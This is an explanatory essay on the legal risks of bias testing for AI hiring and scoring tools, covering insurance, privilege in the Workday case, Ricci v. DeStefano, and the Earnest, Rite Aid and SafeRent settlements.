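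Some insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. It would apply to almost any claim arising from the use of AI. An exclusion limited to generative AI could remove the résumé vendor's cover for the language model that writes summaries but leave it in place for the older model that only calculates a score. The broader exclusion would probably remove cover for both.

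Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI and assess the system before offering terms. Armilla, which began as a tester of AI models, launched a liability policy of this kind with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It covers losses when a model performs worse than expected. Because the insurer pays for these losses, it has a financial reason to want an accurate test, which an auditor paid only by the vendor may lack. But a fault that harms many applicants who never sue costs the insurer nothing, so its approval is weak evidence that a model is fair.

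Underwriters of employment liability insurance have begun to ask which hiring decisions involve AI, whether anyone has tested the system for bias, whether a person reviews rejections, and who pays for claims under the vendor's contract. The employer should answer from its records. If it says recruiters read every borderline résumé when they don't, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim or cancel the policy.

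## How test records can increase legal liability

An employer's test records can show that it took care, but they can also show that it knew about a fault and did nothing. How much they harm the employer's legal position depends on what it did next, whether an applicant can obtain the records, and whether the employer wants to use them in its own defence.

### What a bad result proves

An applicant can win a disparate impact case without showing that the employer knew about the bias, so an employer that never tested can still lose. But an ignored test report makes several parts of a case easier to prove. If the report identified a fairer model that worked equally well and a manager turned it down, the applicant has good evidence that the employer refused an alternative.

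An employer's knowledge can also increase the award. Federal age discrimination law doubles the compensation for lost pay if the violation was wilful, so an applicant who lost $80,000 in pay could receive $160,000. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court confirmed that a violation is wilful if the employer knew its conduct was illegal or showed reckless disregard for whether it was.

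An employer can know about a gap without intending it. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans, nearly all of them men, for public jobs. The Supreme Court held that the state discriminated intentionally only if it chose the policy because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. That was a constitutional case, but courts often reason the same way about employers. A report that the employer ignored can still help persuade a jury of intent, especially alongside an email in which a manager welcomes the result.

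Suppose a test in March would show that the résumé screener wrongly rejects 60 of 150 suitable women, many of them because of career breaks. In June the employer screens a new round of applicants, and a woman it rejects later sues. The first two rows of the table use the same invented odds as the earlier example of an employer's expected loss. The third row assumes that ignoring the report raises the employer's chance of losing to 65% and the award to $1.2 million.

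| What the employer did | What the records show | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ran no test | Nobody checked, and the employer has only the vendor's assurances | 10% × 50% × $1 million = $50,000 |
| Tested in March and repaired the model before June | The employer found a fault, corrected it and tested again | 6% × 40% × $1 million = $24,000 |
| Tested in March and changed nothing | The employer knew about the fault and used the model anyway | 10% × 65% × $1.2 million = $78,000 |

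Women the employer rejected in January can still sue after the repair, and they may ask for the March report. A federal rule of evidence generally stops them from using the repair to prove that the employer was at fault, but many courts do not apply that rule to a report on what went wrong.

A repair can also take longer than the hiring schedule allows. If the employer is hiring in June and the vendor can't deliver a corrected model until August, the employer could have recruiters read every résumé that shows a career break and record why it chose that measure. It would be much harder for the employer to defend itself if its records showed the finding but no decision about how to respond.

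### When the other side can get the records

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, in a process called discovery. HR Law Watch's *AI in Workforce Decisions* (2026) warns employers that a badly structured bias audit can become the plaintiff's "Exhibit A".

The main protection is attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court let a company withhold what employees had told its lawyers about questionable payments to foreign officials, but the government could still ask the employees what had happened.

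If the employer's lawyer writes a memo about the screener's legal risks, the memo is privileged. The applications, scores and interview decisions are not, because the employer would have them even without consulting a lawyer. The applicant's own statistician can use them to calculate the impact ratio of 0.67, so the applicant can show the gap even if privilege hides when the employer learned about it.

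A separate rule protects "work product", which is material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, discusses *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), in which lawyers suing OpenAI had written prompts to test ChatGPT. The *Tremblay* judge held that the prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking and deserved strong protection. Paired résumés that a lawyer designs for a particular lawsuit might qualify too, but a vendor's routine monthly test probably would not.

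### The dispute over Workday's bias tests

Derek Mobley and the other applicants suing Workday asked for the data, code and results of its bias tests. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler agreed that the tests were relevant but held that they were privileged. Favro writes in *AI Governance* that Beeler thought *Upjohn* did not settle the matter because Workday's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice, so handing it over could reveal their thinking. Workday had also allowed only people who needed the material for that advice to see it. Judge Rita Lin upheld the decision in June, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*.

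Workday did have to give the applicants the reports on its own workforce that it files with the government. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Workday uses its own AI tools to hire, so these reports could show whether it knew about possible disparities. Documents unrelated to bias testing can therefore be evidence of what a company knew.

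Accounts differ on whether Workday had to hand over the data behind its tests. PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday had to produce the historical data used in its audits. Houston Harbaugh reports that the court protected the testing data as well as the code and results. It adds that Workday claimed privilege over its lawyers' selection of data and not over raw applicant data, which may explain the difference.

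The applicants also had trouble getting the raw records from Workday's customers. Judge Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to demand its customers' applicant data, and some of those customers had told the applicants to get it from Workday. She encouraged the two sides to find a solution. Facts that no privilege covers can still be hard to obtain when a vendor and an employer each say the other should provide them.

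The privilege ruling is open to question because, if a model selects women at two-thirds of the rate for men, that is a fact about the product regardless of who chose the sample. Other courts need not follow the ruling, and they have rejected similar privilege claims where lawyers played little part in the work. Favro contrasts the ruling with a copyright case against OpenAI, in which the court treated a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs as an ordinary business document.

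Keeping a test privileged also makes it harder to act on. The employer has to limit who sees the results, but the engineer who must remove the career-break penalty needs to know that it exists. ABA Journal's *Beyond the Hype* observes that companies often lose privilege by accident when they leave technical assessments to non-lawyers. The National Law Review recommends a privileged assessment first, then a separate, non-privileged summary for regulators. This can work if the summary is honest, but omitting a bad result could lead to an accusation of concealment.

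### Why using a test in court can expose the rest

A company generally cannot rely on privileged material in court while keeping the inconvenient parts secret. In *Chevron v. Pennzoil* (1992), a federal appeals court held that Pennzoil could not cite its lawyers' advice to defend its conduct and then withhold that advice. Under the federal rules of evidence, a party that deliberately discloses privileged material may also have to disclose other material on the same subject, if fairness requires the court to consider them together.

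Suppose the employer's lawyers commissioned two tests, one in March with an impact ratio of 0.67 and one in June, after the repair, with a ratio of 0.91. If the employer shows the jury the June test, it will probably have to hand over the March test too.

The applicants in the Workday case argued that the company had given up its privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". Judge Beeler disagreed, because mentioning outside the lawsuit that tests exist is not the same as relying on their results in court. Workday kept its privilege partly because it did not use the tests to argue that its products are unbiased.

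An employer should therefore decide before each test whether it wants confidential advice or evidence it can show to others. In places such as California, testing can count in an employer's favour, but only if the employer is willing to disclose the test.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

An employer can also be held liable for acting on a bad result, as New Haven was when it threw out the results of its promotion exams for firefighters. The city had paid a consultancy $100,000 to develop and run the exams, which 118 firefighters took in 2003. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives the pass rates, from which the impact ratios can be calculated.

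| Exam | White | Black | Hispanic | Impact ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 64% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.59 for both groups |
| Lieutenant | 58.1% | 31.6% | 20% | 0.54 and 0.34 |

All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were White. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it discarded them. The city discarded them, and White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed sued and won by five votes to four.

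The majority held that an employer may take such a step because of race only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Large gaps in pass rates were not enough without strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less unequal effects. The city had strong evidence of neither. The consultancy had interviewed officers and accompanied them on duty, and had deliberately included a larger share of minority firefighters in its research. Its contract provided for a technical report on the exams, but the city never asked for it.

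New Haven had measured the gap without establishing whether the exams were valid, so it could not justify either choice. The city was later sued from the other side too, by Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter who challenged the weight it gave to the written exam. In 2011 an appeals court allowed his disparate impact claim to proceed.

The Court said that before using a test, an employer may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Once the employer has set the criteria and people have taken the test, test-takers can legitimately expect the employer not to throw out the results because of race. The timing matters in the same way for the résumé screener.

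| When the employer acts | What it does | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Before accepting applications | Removes the career-break penalty for everyone, because breaks do not predict performance | *Ricci* leaves room for this |
| After scoring applicants | Discards all the scores because too few women passed | Risky without strong evidence that using them would be unlawful |
| After scoring applicants | Adds points to women's scores | Title VII forbids it |
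| After scoring applicants | Scores everyone again because the software read some files as blank | Much safer, because the reason is a technical error |
| Between hiring rounds | Keeps the old results and corrects the model for future applicants | Probably lawful, but open to dispute |

In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the law professor Pauline Kim argued that *Ricci* does not stop an employer from auditing a model and changing it for future applicants. This reading is sensible because future applicants have no results to lose. The Justice Department takes a stricter view of changes meant to alter the racial balance, so the employer should keep evidence that the change both improves the model's predictions of who can do the job and narrows the gap.

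### Earnest and Rite Aid

Two settlements show that regulators can build a case against a company that did little or no testing. The first concerned Earnest, a student-loan company that used models to decide whom to lend to and at what price. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges in the 2025 settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact.

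Until September 2017, one of Earnest's models raised or lowered applicants' scores based on the average loan default rate at their college. The state says this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card. Investigators found internal messages that discussed underwriters' biases. They also found that Earnest's policy required written confirmation that each new lending criterion complied with its fair-lending rules, but its compliance officer had never received any.

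Earnest denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $2.5 million. It must test its lending models every year and after certain events, such as an update or a credible employee complaint. It must also keep an inventory of its models with their test results, set up a team to oversee them, and stop using the college default rate. It must send the state an initial compliance report, then annual reports for three years.

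In the second case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition software to identify suspected shoplifters without taking reasonable steps to test its accuracy before or after introducing it. Rite Aid did not ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the product, although the vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for accuracy. An internal presentation on expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

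Rite Aid had plenty of evidence that the system was failing, even without a formal test. Over about eight months, employees recorded thousands of false matches. One photograph produced more than 900 alerts at over 130 stores in five days. Staff called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC used these records to argue that Rite Aid knew or should have known about the false matches.

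Rite Aid settled with the FTC, which announced a five-year ban on the company's use of face recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid must also delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If it uses any other automated biometric surveillance system, it must monitor the risks and stop using the system if it cannot control them. Having to delete an algorithm may deter companies more than a fine, because they lose their investment in it.

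Neither case went to trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true, but they are still good evidence of what regulators look for. Samuel Levine, who headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau during the Rite Aid case, now runs the New York City department that enforces the hiring-audit law.

### The SafeRent settlement

A settlement can also make outside testing a condition of selling a product. Two Black women who used government housing vouchers sued SafeRent, which scores rental applicants, after landlords turned them down. They alleged that the score discriminated against voucher holders, especially Black and Hispanic ones, by ignoring the value of the vouchers. According to Greater Boston Legal Services' *Rental Applicants Using Housing Vouchers Settle Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action Against SafeRent* (2024), housing authorities pay on average more than 73%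 of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord.

According to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, SafeRent argued that it was not responsible because landlords made the final decision. The judge let the housing discrimination claims continue, and SafeRent settled for up to $2.275 million while denying wrongdoing. The court approved the deal in November 2024.

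The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) bars SafeRent for five years from including a tenant-screening score in reports on voucher holders unless an outside organisation has found the score valid for them. That organisation must be the National Fair Housing Alliance, which is a civil rights group, or another that both sides accept. The limit also applies outside Massachusetts, although only voucher holders denied housing in that state could claim money. In its press release, Greater Boston Legal Services describes validation as a condition for new scores after the five years, but the agreement applies that condition during the five years.

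The condition is well designed because SafeRent cannot choose a lenient auditor on its own and must show that the score works for voucher holders in particular. Good results for tenants in general could hide a failure for this group. But the agreement's list of definitions does not include "valid". A score might predict missed rent accurately and still lead to suitable Black tenants being rejected more often than suitable White ones, so the outcome will depend on which standard the validator applies.

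### Advertising a system as free of bias

A vendor that claims its model is free of bias can face a deception case even if nobody proves discrimination. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of face-recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no gender or racial bias. The settlement bars the company from making such claims unless it has reliable tests to support them.

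Vaguer advertising can also count against a company. Earnest's advertisements mentioned its lending technology. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office argued that customers could reasonably expect Earnest to use that technology legally and to have adequate safeguards against discrimination.

No test can show that a model is free of all bias. The résumé vendor could safely say that an audit of version 3 in June covered 1,000 men and 600 women applying for warehouse jobs and found an impact ratio of 0.91 for women, provided that this is true and people can read the audit. If the vendor advertises the model as "bias-free" while it has an unpublished ratio of 0.67, that result becomes evidence of deception as well as discrimination.

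### Does the risk discourage testing?

Some companies avoid creating records. Interviewees in the 2022 study of hazard analysis said that fear of liability had discouraged companies from examining dangers. Auditors in New York described clients who paid for a bias audit and then kept it private. The ABA Journal article argues that companies need legal protection to look for faults without fear that the findings will harm them.

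The figures in the first table show why. Compared with not testing, finding and repairing the fault saves $26,000, while finding and ignoring it costs $28,000 more. If r is the chance that managers will act on a bad result, testing lowers the expected loss when

26,000 × r > 28,000 × (1 − r)

which means that r must be above about 52%, even before the cost of the test. A lawyer who doubts that managers will pay for repairs therefore has a reason to advise against testing.

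But ignorance is a weak defence. Disparate impact law does not require knowledge of the disparity, and an applicant who gets the hiring records can find it without the employer's help. Massachusetts can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per violation when a company knew or should have known that it was breaking consumer protection law, so a company that chose not to test may be no better off than one that did. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company that strongly suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it as if it had known. Rite Aid's case shows that everyday records can reveal a fault even when no test does.

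An employer that fears creating evidence against itself has better reason to arrange for repairs in advance than to avoid testing. Before the March test, it could reserve money for repairs, agree on a deadline with the vendor, and name the person who can suspend the model, each of which would raise r.

### Proposals to protect good-faith testing

Some companies have asked courts to recognise a privilege for honest self-criticism, arguing that organisations will not examine themselves if their opponents can read the results. Federal courts have mostly been reluctant to do so. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, partly because companies have other good reasons to do them. This reasoning is weaker for bias tests, because a company often loses money directly from an accident but may lose none when it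 wrongly rejects an applicant.

US lending law offers a more promising model. In 1996 Congress created a privilege for lenders that voluntarily test whether they comply with fair-lending law. A lender whose test shows a likely violation keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action. A lender also loses the privilege if it uses the results as a defence.

The privilege covers only information that the test creates, such as the results of sending matched pairs of pretend borrowers to a branch. It does not cover an analysis of real loan files. A similar rule for hiring would protect an experiment with invented résumés but not an impact ratio calculated from real applicants. This limit is sensible because rejected applicants could still use the records of their own treatment.

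Extending this privilege to hiring would be better than protecting every test that a lawyer supervises. An employer could keep its experiment private only if it repaired the screener. Courts would still have to decide what counts as adequate repair, and some applicants would lose useful evidence about the period before the repair.

Outside researchers need a different kind of protection, because a vendor may threaten to sue them or close their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to take either step against people who test their models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), two researchers wanted to use fictitious profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination, but the sites' terms forbade such profiles. A federal judge ruled that breaking those terms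 would not violate the main US computer crime law, but the ruling did not stop the sites from blocking the researchers or suing them for breach of contract.
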